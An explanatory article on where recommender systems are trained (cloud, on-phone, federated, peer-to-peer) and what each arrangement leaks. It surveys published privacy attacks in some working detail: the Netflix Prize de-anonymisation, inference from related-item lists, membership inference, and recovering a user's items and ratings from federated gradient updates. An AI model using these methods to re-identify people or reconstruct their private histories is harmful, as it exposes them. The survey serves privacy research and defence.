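# On-device versus cloud training of recommender systems: what each exposes and what the evidence shows about data leakage

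## How recommenders are trained in the cloud and on devices

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as videos, shoes or nearby restaurants, to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. It learns from interaction data, the record of which items each person clicked, bought, watched, rated or visited. Traditionally, the operator keeps this record on its servers and trains the system there. Since about 2019, researchers have developed an alternative in which the record stays on each person's phone and the training happens there.

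Proponents of on-device training usually present it as a gain in privacy, but the size of that gain is less clear. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* that a server which only combines models avoids leaking its clients' private data. A few pages later, they write that what those clients upload can still reveal what they did. Which statement fits a given system depends on what leaves the device, who receives it and what the recipient can work out from it.

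### Interaction data and matrix factorisation

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a rating from one to five. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system logs, such as a view or a purchase. A viewing log doesn't record dislikes the way low ratings do, because a film missing from the log may be one the user would hate or one they have never heard of.

The classic method for learning from either kind is matrix factorisation. The data can be arranged in a table with a row for every user, a column for every item, and nearly every cell blank. Matrix factorisation predicts the missing values by giving each user and each item an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. A user's predicted score for an item is the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

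With embeddings of two numbers, a user, Ana, might have (1.0, 0.5), a cooking series (0.8, 0.2) and a war film (−0.4, 0.6). Ana's score for the series is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Her score for the war film is 1.0 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so the series ranks higher. These numbers typically start out random, with no assigned meaning, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. It measures how wrong the predictions are, calculates whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the error, and moves each number a small step in that direction.

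Now Ana watches the series. A log of implicit feedback contains only positives, and a model could fit those perfectly by giving every item a high score. The usual remedy is negative sampling, in which the training program draws some items the user did not interact with and treats them as zeros. The survey *On-Device Recommender Systems* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version with as many random negatives as positives. To calculate the errors, the program first converts each score into a probability with the sigmoid function. The series' score of 0.9 becomes 0.71, and the right answer was 1, so the error is −0.29. The war film, drawn here as the negative sample, had a score of −0.1, which becomes 0.48. Its right answer was 0, so the error is +0.48.

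The gradient for each item's embedding is the item's error times Ana's embedding. With a step size of 0.1, the embeddings move to (0.83, 0.21) for the series, (−0.45, 0.58) for the war film and (1.04, 0.48) for Ana. The scores are now about 0.97 for the series and −0.19 for the war film. The embedding of a third title, which Ana did not watch and the program did not sample, does not change.

### Four arrangements

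In cloud training, the phone only sends data and displays results. The operator's server assembles the table of users and items, learns embeddings for both, and computes the recommendations.

The operator can also train the model in the cloud as before and then send it to the phone, which does the ranking. The main obstacle is the model's size. A 2024 tutorial by Yin, Chen and colleagues, also titled *On-Device Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a model with 10,000 items and 128 numbers per embedding. The item embeddings contain 1.28 million numbers, about 95% of the whole model. With ten million items, the embeddings alone would take up roughly 5 gigabytes. Much of the research on on-device recommenders is therefore about compressing embeddings and doesn't address where the training data is stored.

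"On-device" often means only that the model runs on the user's device. The tutorial counts such systems as on-device recommenders, with "no on-device training needed". A company could therefore truthfully advertise on-device recommendations while training the model on a complete central log of everyone's clicks.

Some designs split the work between device and cloud more finely. *Cloud-Device Collaborative Agents for Sequential Recommendation* (Long, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in which the phone keeps the raw interaction history and does the final ranking. A small language model on the phone summarizes the user's habits, under instructions not to name specific items, and sends the summary to a large language model in the cloud along with a cleaned-up version of the user's request. The cloud model uses both to plan a search for 500 to 5,000 candidate items.

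Federated training moves the training itself. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, define it as many clients solving a learning problem together under a central server's coordination. Each client keeps its raw data and sends only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation". (In some recommender research the clients are whole companies. Each company then holds its own users' data in the ordinary way, which is a different problem from the one here.) For a recommender, one round goes like this:

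1. The server, which holds the current item embeddings, selects some devices and sends the embeddings to them.
2. Each device combines them with its own user embedding, which it creates the first time it takes part.
3. The device trains on its local interaction data, much as in Ana's example, for one or more passes.
4. It keeps the user embedding and returns an update for the items, either the changed embeddings or the gradients.
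5. The server averages the updates into new item embeddings and starts the next round.

The average is usually weighted, so a device with 200 interactions counts twice as much as one with 100. In the plain version, the server therefore also needs each device's interaction count, which shows how much that person has watched or bought.

The approach began with *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System* (2019), by Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues at Huawei. Collaborative filtering means recommending items based on many people's interactions, and matrix factorisation is one way to do it. Their version differs in some details from the loop above. It counts every item the user has not viewed as a zero instead of sampling negatives, and gives these zeros less weight than the ones that mark viewed items. The device solves for its user embedding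 in a single calculation rather than many small steps. It then returns a gradient for every item in the catalogue, and the server sums the gradients instead of averaging them.

The Huawei team set out to show that moving training onto devices preserves accuracy. They tested on MovieLens-1M, a public set of about a million ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 people, which they converted to implicit feedback by treating every rated film as watched. The centrally trained model got 30.1% of its top ten recommendations right, and the federated one got 29.9%. On a set of video views from Huawei's own service, the figures were 9.2% and 9.1%. This is decent evidence that the mathematics still works when training is spread across devices. The experiments were small, though. Embeddings had at most four numbers, and the Huawei data covered only people who had watched more than 20 videos.

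The paper supports its privacy claim with an argument but no experiment. The team reason that the server does not need to know who sent which gradients because it only adds them together. They left attacks to future work. The argument is weak because the server adds the gradients only after receiving them. *FastPFRec* (2026), which proposes putting intermediate nodes between phones and the server, argues that the server in such systems can often trace updates back to specific clients.

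Experiments and large deployments also differ in how often each device sends updates. According to Avent and colleagues, federated training across consumer devices typically runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices per round drawn from a population of a million or more. They expect a given device to take part in a training task only once. In many recommender papers, including the Huawei one, every device instead takes part in every round, so the server receives many updates computed from the same person's history.

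The remaining option is to train without a central model. Training on one phone alone exposes the least, but Yin and colleagues note that one person's history usually contains too little data to produce good recommendations. One workaround is to start from a cloud-trained model and have each phone fine-tune it on local data. The fine-tuning can stay private, but the starting model was still trained on somebody's interaction data.

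Another workaround is to train recommenders across phones that exchange information directly. In these peer-to-peer systems, each device trains its own model and exchanges information with a set of "neighbours", the devices of people with similar tastes. In the designs that Yin and colleagues survey, some devices swap models or gradients, others swap predictions on a public set of items, and a few swap ratings or lists of items. Finding good neighbours also carries a privacy risk. Friends can find each other without help, but matching strangers requires a server that can compare them, and in several designs the server uses their profiles, locations or user embeddings.

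### Who receives what

The table shows what each arrangement exposes to each observer. It assumes encrypted connections and none of the extra protections, such as added noise, that some systems use.

| Arrangement | Operator | Other users | Someone with the finished model | Network observer | Someone with access to the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud training | All interaction data, and both sets of embeddings | Only their own recommendations, which other people's data helped shape | User and item embeddings, if the copy includes both | Timing and volume of the app's traffic | Whatever the app displays or stores, often including the account's history |
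| Cloud training, model runs on the phone | The interaction data used for training, and anything the app still reports | The model, since every phone has a copy | Item embeddings and scoring rules | Model downloads, and any reporting traffic | The model, and the recent history it ranks with |
| Federated training | An update from each selected device, and the combined model | The shared model, in every round they join | Item embeddings and scoring rules, without user embeddings | When a device takes part, and how much it sends | Interaction data, user embedding and shared model |
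| Training between peers | Nothing, or the details it uses to match neighbours | A neighbour's model, gradients, predictions or, in some designs, interactions | One person's model | Which devices exchange data, and when | Interaction data, own model and whatever neighbours sent |
| Fully local training | Nothing from training | Nothing | One person's model, if someone copies it off the phone | No training traffic | Interaction data and model |

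Moving data off the server exposes less to the operator but tends to expose more to other parties. Other users never receive a model trained in the cloud, whereas every participant in federated training receives the model repeatedly. In peer-to-peer training, a stranger may receive a model fitted to one person.

The operator's cell in the federated row also depends on how the operator behaves. A curious server follows the protocol and studies what it receives. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) notes that a tampering server can, for example, choose which clients take part or send a specially altered model to a chosen target. The overview leaves out network observers because it assumes that strong encryption protects every connection. That assumption is reasonable for a well-built app, but *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026)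 still counts eavesdropping as a threat where client security is poor. Encryption also does not hide the timing or volume of traffic.

### What an attacker may ask, and how researchers score the answer

An attacker with any of this material may try one of three attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given person or interaction was in the training data. In reconstruction, the goal is to recover every item a person interacted with. In attribute inference, the goal is to infer a trait, such as age or gender, that was not an input to the attack.

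What membership inference exposes depends on whether it identifies a person or a particular interaction in the training data. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, point out that identifying a person may show only that they use the service, whereas identifying an interaction in a medical recommender can reveal treatment for HIV. They also stress that membership refers to what the model trained on, which can differ from what the person did. An operator may train on a sample of its logs, so a real purchase can be absent from the training data. On a phone that trains on everything it stores, the two are nearly the same, and testing every item in the catalogue for membership amounts to reconstructing the user's history.

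Outsiders rarely obtain the parameters of a cloud-trained model, so most membership attacks on such models use only recommendation lists. He and colleagues find that attacks using parameters appear mainly in research on federated recommenders, where updates expose the parameters.

Papers score these attacks with four measures. Suppose an update covers 100 items, of which the user watched 20 and 80 are negative samples. An attack flags 25 items as watched, 15 of them correctly.

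| Measure | Plain meaning | This attack | Flagging 25 at random | What sets the chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that the user really watched | 0.60 | 0.20 | The share of watched items among the candidates |
| Recall | Share of watched items that the attack flagged | 0.75 | 0.25 | The share of candidates flagged |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are | 0.67 | 0.22 | Both of the above |
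| AUC | Chance that the attack ranks a random watched item above a random unwatched one | Needs the full ranking | 0.50 | Always 0.50 |

Precision and recall are also standard measures of recommendation quality, as in the Huawei comparison. High values there are good for the user, but they are bad for the user when they measure how well an attack works.

The F1 score an attacker would get by chance depends on the mix of watched and unwatched items among the candidates. An attacker who simply flags all 100 items gets an F1 of 0.33. If the update covered 20 watched items and only 20 negative samples, flagging everything would score 0.67, the same as the attack in the table. If the candidates were all 3,952 films in MovieLens, it would score 0.01. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many negatives were among the candidates.

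## What cloud training exposes, and which part of it local data removes

Cloud training can expose interaction data in three ways: someone can obtain the stored records, the operator can publish or share a copy, or the trained model can reveal its training data. Keeping the data on phones removes most of the risk from stored and published records. It reduces the risk from the model much less, because the model learns from the same behaviour wherever it is trained.

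### The stored records

An operator that trains in the cloud holds a readable history for every user, and anyone who obtains a copy can read it without attacking the model. *Privacy in Recommender Systems* warns that the operator may abuse this information, sell it or lose it to a hacker. Employees with database access can look up people they know, and a court can order the operator to hand over someone's history.

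Netflix's records show how much data a single copy can contain. In October 2006 the company, then the world's largest online DVD rental service, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers. The release covered six years of dated ratings from about an eighth of its customers (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*). The full database was presumably several times larger.

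Some of the risk comes from ordinary business decisions. Netflix's privacy policy at the time classed film ratings as non-personal information and allowed the company to disclose them "on an anonymous basis". Operators can also combine records they collected for different purposes. *Privacy in Recommender Systems* gives the example of Google, which announced it was merging information from all its services into a single profile.

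If histories stay on phones, a thief has to break into the phones one at a time, and the operator has no central table of them to sell or hand over. This protects people only if training was the operator's main reason for keeping the records. A shop needs to know what it sold to ship it, and a video service needs to know which film to stream. Either company could move all its training onto phones and still have everyone's history in its order database or server logs.

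### Records released without names

Netflix published subscribers' ratings for a contest that offered $1 million for improving its recommendations. It removed names but kept the ratings and their dates. The company told contestants that they probably couldn't identify even their own records reliably, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that this was wrong. Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, with rough ratings and dates, perhaps from a chat at work. The attack scores every record in the dataset by how closely its ratings and dates match this knowledge. Films with fewer ratings count for more, because each film's weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.

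The highest-scoring record isn't necessarily the right one, since the target may not be in the sample. The attack accepts a match only if the best score beats the second best by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. When the researchers tested this rule by deleting the target's record and rerunning the attack, it usually found no match.

Very little knowledge was enough:

| What the attacker knows | Result |
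|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% of records identified |
| Two ratings, with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% of records identified |
| Six of eight films outside the 500 most rated, without dates | 84% of records identified |

Even when two ratings did not single out a record, they narrowed the search from 480,189 candidates to the equivalent of about eight.

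The attack works because people's histories overlap little. Even ignoring ratings and dates, most subscribers had no counterpart in the dataset with a moderately similar set of films. Many had also rated obscure films, with 90% rating at least five outside the top 500. Netflix seems to have changed the data very little. For two people the researchers knew in the dataset, it had altered at most 1 of 306 ratings and 5 of 229. Heavier alterations might have hidden people better but would have made the data less useful for building recommenders.

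In most of these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the dataset itself, with errors added. There is much less evidence from attacks that used outside sources. Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and searched for the same people in the Netflix data. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. For nearly everyone else, the gap was no more than 2. The researchers had no independent way to confirm the matches, but gaps that large are hard to attribute to chance. They inferred one of the two people's politics from his private history and made guesses about his religion.

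Like Netflix, the internet company AOL released supposedly anonymous user data. It published the search records of a large group of its users, then took them down in August 2006. An operator that never collects users' histories cannot release them.

The Netflix result also weakens the Huawei team's argument that the server need not know who sent which gradients. If the server can work out a list of films from an anonymous update, anyone who already knows a few of the sender's films may be able to identify the sender from that list.

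### Purchases inferred from public lists

Many sites publish lists of related items, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". These lists combine the behaviour of thousands or millions of people without naming anyone, but Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011), in *You Might Also Like*, used them to infer what individuals had bought, read or watched.

Their attack relies on changes in the lists over time. Suppose a colleague knows from Ana's public reviews that she owns a Finnish grammar, a beekeeping manual, a guide to lighthouses and a collection of obscure poems. The colleague checks the related-item lists for all four books every week. One week, a handbook on divorce appears on all four lists. Hardly anyone else owns all four books, so the most likely explanation is that Ana bought the handbook, which made it slightly more related to the other books she owns.

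In the simplest version, the attacker counts how many of the known items' lists a new item has entered or climbed, and infers a purchase when the count passes a threshold. Known items work best if they are obscure or come from different genres. Movement on a bestseller's list usually reflects a general trend, and knowing about two seasons of the same television series helps the attacker little more than knowing about one.

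The researchers tried the attack on real services and on a simulation:

- On Hunch, a recommendation site that published numerical measures of how its items were related, the attack recovered a third of the test users' secret answers without a single error.
- On LibraryThing, where people catalogue their books, it made 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy. A stricter threshold gave 6 per user at 90%.
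- On a simulated system similar to Amazon's, which used the Netflix Prize data, it inferred 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users at 90% accuracy.

They also ran a small test on Amazon itself, but had no way of checking the answers.

The attack recovers only a small part of a person's history, limited to items added while the attacker is watching, and the attacker must already know some of that history. It can still cause harm, because it works best on unusual purchases by people with unusual tastes and requires no tools beyond a web browser.

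Calandrino and colleagues also describe an active attack on systems that recommend what similar users chose. The attacker opens several fake accounts and fills them with items the target is known to have. The system then treats the target as a close match for these accounts and recommends the target's other items to them.

### Detecting whether someone's data trained the model

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) introduced membership inference on recommenders. The attacker sees a person's interaction history and the items recommended to them, and tries to tell whether the history was in the training data. Because the attacker already has the history, a successful attack reveals only that the operator trained on it. That can still be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the training data has a certain illness. The researchers point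 out that people could also use the method to check whether a company had trained on their data without permission.

The attack assumes that recommendations resemble a person's history more closely if the model was trained on that history. To measure the resemblance, the attacker first factorises a separate table of ratings, which gives every item an embedding. The attacker then averages the embeddings of the items in the person's history and subtracts the average for the recommended items. If the history averages (0.8, 0.2) and the recommendations average (0.7, 0.3), the difference is (0.1, −0.1). If the recommendations averaged (0.1, 0.6) instead, the difference would be (0.7, −0.4), which is larger and would suggest that the model wasn't trained on this person's history.

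To learn which difference vectors indicate membership, the attacker needs examples from users whose membership is known. The attacker gets these by building a shadow recommender, an imitation of the target trained on other data, and knows whose histories went into it. The attacker then trains a small neural network to separate the shadow recommender's members from its non-members, and applies that network to the target.

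Zhang and colleagues tested this on Amazon music ratings, listening data from the music service Last.fm, and MovieLens-1M. They used three algorithms: one that recommends items similar to those a user already has, a form of matrix factorisation, and a neural network. On MovieLens, when the shadow recommender used the right algorithm and similar data, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.998. Results were much more fragile on the Amazon data:

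| Algorithm of the shadow recommender | AUC against item similarity | AUC against matrix factorisation | AUC against neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item similarity | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.750 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.843 | 0.775 | 0.554 |
| Neural network | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.987 |

An attacker who wrongly guessed that the target was a neural network would have done no better than a coin toss.

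*Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does not require guessing. The attacker opens a new account with no history and records what the system recommends to it, which is usually a list of popular items. The attacker then calculates how far the target's recommendations are from this list and from the target's history. If they are closer to the history, the attack classifies the target as a member.

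The attack takes seconds and does not involve imitating the target system. Across five recommenders and three datasets (MovieLens-1M, Amazon beauty products and grocery purchases), its accuracy ranged from 62% to 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the beauty and grocery data, it never mistook a non-member for a member. It missed many members in some settings, finding only 24% of them in the test with 62% accuracy.

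### The trouble with the non-members

In both sets of experiments, the system gave members personalised recommendations and gave everyone else the most popular items. The attacks therefore had to distinguish a personalised list from a list of popular items, which is fairly easy. For the empty-account attack, it can be trivial. If a non-member receives exactly the same list as the empty account, the distance between the two lists is zero, and the attack cannot misclassify that person as a member. This probably explains why the attack classified every non-member correctly.

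Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence that draws non-members' recommendations at random from a larger pool of popular items and changes nothing for members. It reduced the attack's performance by more than 12%, 33% and 41% against the three algorithms. This also suggests that much of the attack's signal came from the fixed list of popular items given to non-members, not from anything the model had memorised about its members.

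Real services often personalise for people whose data they did not train on, who may have opted out of training or been active outside the period the training data covers. He and colleagues call the popular-items assumption "brittle" and note that recommenders which work from a sequence of recent actions can personalise for members and non-members alike. Such a system uses a person's history to rank items for them, so its recommendations can resemble that history even if it played no part in training.

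Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Reference Recommendation Based Membership Inference Attack Against Hybrid-Based Recommender Systems*. They attacked two recommenders that use traits such as age, gender and occupation as well as interactions, and so can personalise even for someone with no history. Against these recommenders, the accuracy of the attack by Zhang and colleagues dropped to between 49% and 55%, roughly chance.

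That result is weaker support for the objection than it seems, because the 2026 comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to personalisation. The shadow recommender also used a different algorithm from the targets and learned from job-matching data, while the targets recommended films. In Chi and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the shadow attack already scored about 50% in most of the MovieLens tests with mismatched shadow recommenders, even though non-members there received popular items.

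The 2026 paper also proposes an attack that replaces the popular list with a reference list specific to the target. The attacker queries the system twice, once with the target's traits and history and once with the traits alone, which produces the reference list. If the recommendations from the first query are closer to the target's history than to the reference list, the attack classifies the target as a member. Its accuracy on two MovieLens datasets was between 75% and 93%. With the threshold set so that only 1% of non-members were wrongly flagged, it identified between 56% and 99.8% of members.

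Personalising recommendations for everyone is therefore not a reliable defence. However, the new attack requires more access, because the attacker must be able to submit someone's traits with and without their history. Few public apps would allow that directly.

### Detecting a single interaction

*Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MINER, an attack that tests individual interactions instead of whole histories. It tries to tell whether a given item was in a person's training data, using only the list of items recommended to that person.

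MINER calculates how similar the candidate item is to each recommended item, giving more weight to those near the top of the list. Rare items have few interactions, so their embeddings tend to be poor. MINER compensates by using a public knowledge graph, a database of facts such as who wrote a book or which genre it belongs to. It also has two branches, one trained on the natural mix of interactions and one on a mix with more rare items.

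MINER was tested on Amazon books, Last.fm and the review site Yelp, against three recommenders that themselves use knowledge graphs. On the book data, it classified 81% to 82% of the test pairs correctly. For the less popular 80% of items, accuracy was 76% to 78%, compared with 52% to 61% for an adapted version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

These figures come from a test in which half the pairs were real interactions. With false alarms limited to 5% of the non-interactions, MINER found 15% to 17% of the real interactions. The book dataset has 24,915 items, and the average user interacted with about 10 of them. At those rates, testing every item for one user would flag about two real interactions and about 1,245 false ones.

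MINER is therefore a poor tool for reconstructing someone's history, but it could help confirm a suspicion. If an attacker thought it 50% likely that a person had bought a certain book, a flag at this threshold would raise that to about 76%. He et al. describe a later likelihood-ratio attack, RecLiRA, as stronger when false alarms must be rare.

The test also doesn't show whether MINER detects memorised interactions or only predicts people's tastes. Its non-members were items that the person had not interacted with and mostly would not have chosen anyway, so a program that simply predicted tastes would also score well. A cleaner test of memorisation would compare interactions in the training data with real interactions left out of it. The distinction may matter little to the person concerned, though, because a correct guess about a medical treatment does harm whether it comes from memorisation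 or prediction.

### What a federated model could still reveal

All of these attacks on trained models use the system's recommendations, and none depends on where the training took place. In the Huawei experiments, federated and central training produced recommendations of nearly equal accuracy, so the federated model had evidently learned people's tastes about as well. Its recommendations would probably leak about as much information too. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above attacked a federated recommender.

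On-device ranking, however, can keep recommendations visible only to the phone's owner. An outside attacker then has nothing to compare, unless the list leaks some other way.

Related-item lists are harder to protect. Federated training sends the item embeddings to every participant, who can use them to calculate which items are close together. Someone who takes part in several rounds could save each version and look for changes, much as Calandrino and colleagues did with public lists. A single purchase may be hard to spot if thousands of phones contributed to the round, but the lists on Amazon and LibraryThing also combined many people's behaviour. Adding noise during training, whether in the cloud or on phones, can limit what any one person contributes, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

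Federated training also creates a source of leakage that cloud training does not have: the updates that each phone sends to the server.

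## Why a model update contains information about what the user did

A phone can send the server either gradients for the item embeddings or the changed embeddings, but the choice makes little difference to privacy. The server has the embeddings it sent out, so it can subtract them from the ones the phone returns. After a single training step, dividing the difference by the step size, which the server normally sets, gives the gradients with their signs reversed. What the gradients show about a person depends on how training calculates them.

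### The gradient for a single item

In Ana's example, the gradient for each item's embedding was the item's error times her embedding. This rule follows from logistic loss, the usual measure of error for such models. Let u be the user embedding, v the item embedding, p the predicted probability and y the label, which is 1 for a chosen item and 0 for a negative sample. The loss is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0.

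One of the two factors in the gradient for the item embedding is the rate at which the loss changes with the score. For a chosen item, the loss −log p changes with p at the rate −1/p, and p changes with the score at the rate p(1 − p), so the product is p − 1. For a negative sample, the loss is −log(1 − p), and the same calculation gives p. Both results equal p − y, where y is 1 for a chosen item and 0 for a negative sample.

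The other factor is the rate at which the score changes with the item embedding. Raising the first number in v by a tiny amount raises the dot product by that amount times the first number in u, and likewise for the other numbers, so this factor is u itself. The result is:

gradient for an item = (p − y) × u

An item not used in training adds nothing to the loss, so its gradient is zero. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p − y is negative for a chosen item and positive for a negative sample, so their gradients point in opposite directions. Every gradient in the update is a multiple of the user embedding, which never leaves the phone.

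### Reading an update

Suppose the user embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the phone trains on one chosen item and one negative sample.

| Item | Embedding | Score | Probability | Label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen item | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1 | (−0.26, −0.34) |
| Negative sample | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | (0.36, 0.48) |
| Third item | Any | Not calculated | Not calculated | None | (0, 0) |

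The server has only the embeddings and the gradients, which show that the third item took no part. In the other two gradients, the first number is about three quarters of the second, so the user embedding must be a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). These two gradients point in opposite directions, so the user chose one of the items and the other is a negative sample.

The server can't yet tell which item the user chose. A user with the embedding (−0.6, −0.8) who had chosen the second item, with the first as a negative sample, would have sent the same update. This holds for any number of items, because reversing every label along with the sign of the user embedding leaves all the gradients unchanged. But if the server has sorted 100 items into two groups, it only has to learn which group the user chose.

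The server can often use the sampling ratio to tell which group of items the user chose. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, use four negative samples for each chosen item. They assume that the server knows this ratio, which is reasonable because the server sets it and sends it to every phone. If one group has 20 items and the other has 80, the user chose the 20.

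Counting cannot identify the group of chosen items when the two groups are the same size. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) matches each chosen item with one negative sample and trains on the difference between their scores, so the two gradients in a pair are exact opposites. But the paper also notes that some interactions, such as likes, follows and comments, are public. One public like for an item in the update would identify the chosen group.

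Popularity is another clue, since people tend to choose popular items, while randomly sampled negatives are mostly obscure items. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) uses the same kind of gradients to derive that more popular items end up with longer embeddings. The server has all the item embeddings, so it may be able to estimate popularity without viewing figures.

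Once the server has the labels, it can also calculate the length of the user embedding. If the length is L, the negative sample's score is 0.4L and its gradient has length L × sigmoid(0.4L). The observed length is 0.60, so L must be 1. This gives the server the private user embedding, which it can use to predict the user's interest in every item in the catalogue.

### What repeated updates add

Several updates from the same phone can be enough to identify the items a user chose, without analyzing the gradients' directions. *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that negative sampling prevents a single round from conclusively revealing the chosen items, but that patterns across rounds may expose them as the negatives change.

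Comparing a few updates can be enough to roughly identify which films someone has watched. Suppose a person has watched 20 of the 3,952 films in MovieLens, and their phone trains on all 20 in every round, along with 80 unwatched films newly picked at random as negative samples. Each unwatched film has about a 2% chance of being in a given update, so two updates will share the 20 watched films and, on average, 1.6 others. Across three updates, the average number of others falls to 0.03.

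This works only if the server receives several updates from the same phone, which is common in recommender experiments but not in large deployments.

Some models don't use negative samples. A system that predicts star ratings can train on rated items alone, so the non-zero gradients in a single update identify every item the person rated. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *A federated graph neural network framework for privacy-preserving personalization* that a server could recover a user's full history this way. *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026) describes the same leak in a system that compresses each embedding into a string of bits.

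The original Huawei system avoids the pattern of zeros because its phones return gradients for the whole catalogue. The labels still affect those gradients, though, so viewing an item changes its gradient.

### From gradients to star ratings

A model update can reveal a user's ratings as well as which items they rated. Mi and colleagues note that high and low ratings produce gradients of different sizes. But size alone isn't enough to identify the rating, because a large gradient could come from a large prediction error or from a user embedding with a large norm.

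Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, showed how a server could separate the two using successive updates. Their model uses squared error. Leaving out a constant factor, the gradient G for an item with rating r is:

G = (r − u · v) × u

The bracket is the prediction error. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. The ratios between the numbers in G give the direction of the user embedding, so only one multiplier, k, is unknown.
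2. Dividing G by the user embedding gives the error. Adding the predicted rating gives the true rating, expressed in terms of k.
3. The server knows the rule by which the phone updates its user embedding. It can therefore write the next user embedding in terms of k too.
4. The next update gives a second expression for the same rating. Setting the two expressions equal leaves one equation with one unknown, which the server can solve numerically.
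5. Putting k back into the expression from step 2 gives the rating.

Suppose a film has the embedding (1, 0) and the phone sends the gradient (2, 4). The user embedding must be (k, 2k) for some number k, so the predicted rating is k, the error is 2/k and the true rating is 2/k + k. The gradient doesn't determine the rating, because a k of 1 gives three stars, about 3.4 gives four and about 4.6 gives five.

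The phone then adds 0.1 × error × film embedding to its user embedding, which becomes (k + 0.2/k, 2k). Updates from many phones have moved the film's embedding to (1.25, 0.5), and in the next round the phone sends (0.6, 1). The error is now 1 ÷ (2k), or 0.5/k, and the predicted rating is 2.25k + 0.25/k. The true rating is therefore 0.75/k + 2.25k. This equals 2/k + k only if k is 1 or −1. If k were −1, the rating would be −3, so k is 1 and the user gave the film three stars.

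In a single update, each rated item gives one equation and one unknown rating. The multiplier is also unknown, so there is one more unknown than there are equations. The second update helps because it adds equations without adding unknowns.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The server can link both updates to the same person, and both arrive exact and unencrypted.
- The phone takes one gradient step per round on the same set of ratings.
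- The server knows the item embeddings and the update rule.

Chai and colleagues also leave out the regularisation terms that training often includes to keep embeddings small. This omission matters little if the server has the regularisation strength, because the missing terms depend only on embeddings already in the equations.

The paper shows that keeping ratings on the phone does not by itself keep them secret. It does not test the recovery on real data, give a success rate, or prove that the equation has only one sensible solution. Its experiments measure the speed of the proposed remedy, homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up gradients it cannot read.

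### What blurs the picture

Real systems are more complicated than these examples. The table shows how common features of training affect what a server can read from one phone's unencrypted update.

| Feature | Hides which items took part? | Hides which ones the user chose? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural scoring | No | Partly |
| Many local steps | No | Partly |
| Adam optimiser | No | Partly |
| Regularisation | No, if the server knows its strength | Partly, if it restrains the item updates |
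| Larger batches | No | No |
| Random cover items | Partly | Not once the server has picked out the real items |
| Sending only some item embeddings | No, if the phone sends just the ones it used | No |

Many recommenders feed the user and item embeddings into a neural network instead of taking their dot product. An item's gradient is then its prediction error times the direction of change in its embedding that would most raise the score. That direction varies from item to item, so the gradients no longer lie along a single line.

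A network can make the labels easier to infer in one respect. If it joined the two embeddings end to end and were purely linear, the direction that raises the score would depend only on the network's weights. A server that had those weights could then infer each label from the gradient's sign, without having to rule out a mirror-image user. Real networks are not linear, but the server may still know the direction approximately. In the design by Lim and colleagues, each phone keeps its scoring network private, so the server doesn't have the weights it would need to do this.

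A phone that trains for several steps sends only the total change. The user embedding changes at each step, so the item gradients point along slightly different lines. In the example with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), one step of size 0.1 moves it to about (0.62, 0.77). Chosen items and negative samples still tend to move in opposite directions. If the phone draws new negatives on every pass through its data, chosen items may also stand out because training has updated them many times and most negatives only once.

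**Adam**, a widely used optimiser, scales the step for each number according to the size of its recent gradients. On the first step, every number with a non-zero gradient moves by about the same amount. At a step size of 0.001, the chosen item in the example moves by (0.001, 0.001) and the negative sample by (−0.001, −0.001). The server can no longer recover the ratio of 0.6 to 0.8, but it can still see two groups moving in opposite directions.

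Ordinary regularisation pulls every embedding slightly towards zero. If a phone applies it to the whole catalogue, even untouched items have non-zero gradients, but the server can calculate this pull from the embeddings it sent out and subtract it. Yuan and colleagues propose a different kind, which adds a penalty when item embeddings move away from the versions the phone received. This shifts more of the learning into the private user embedding and weakens the signal in the update. It does not hide which items were untouched, because their embeddings still do not change.

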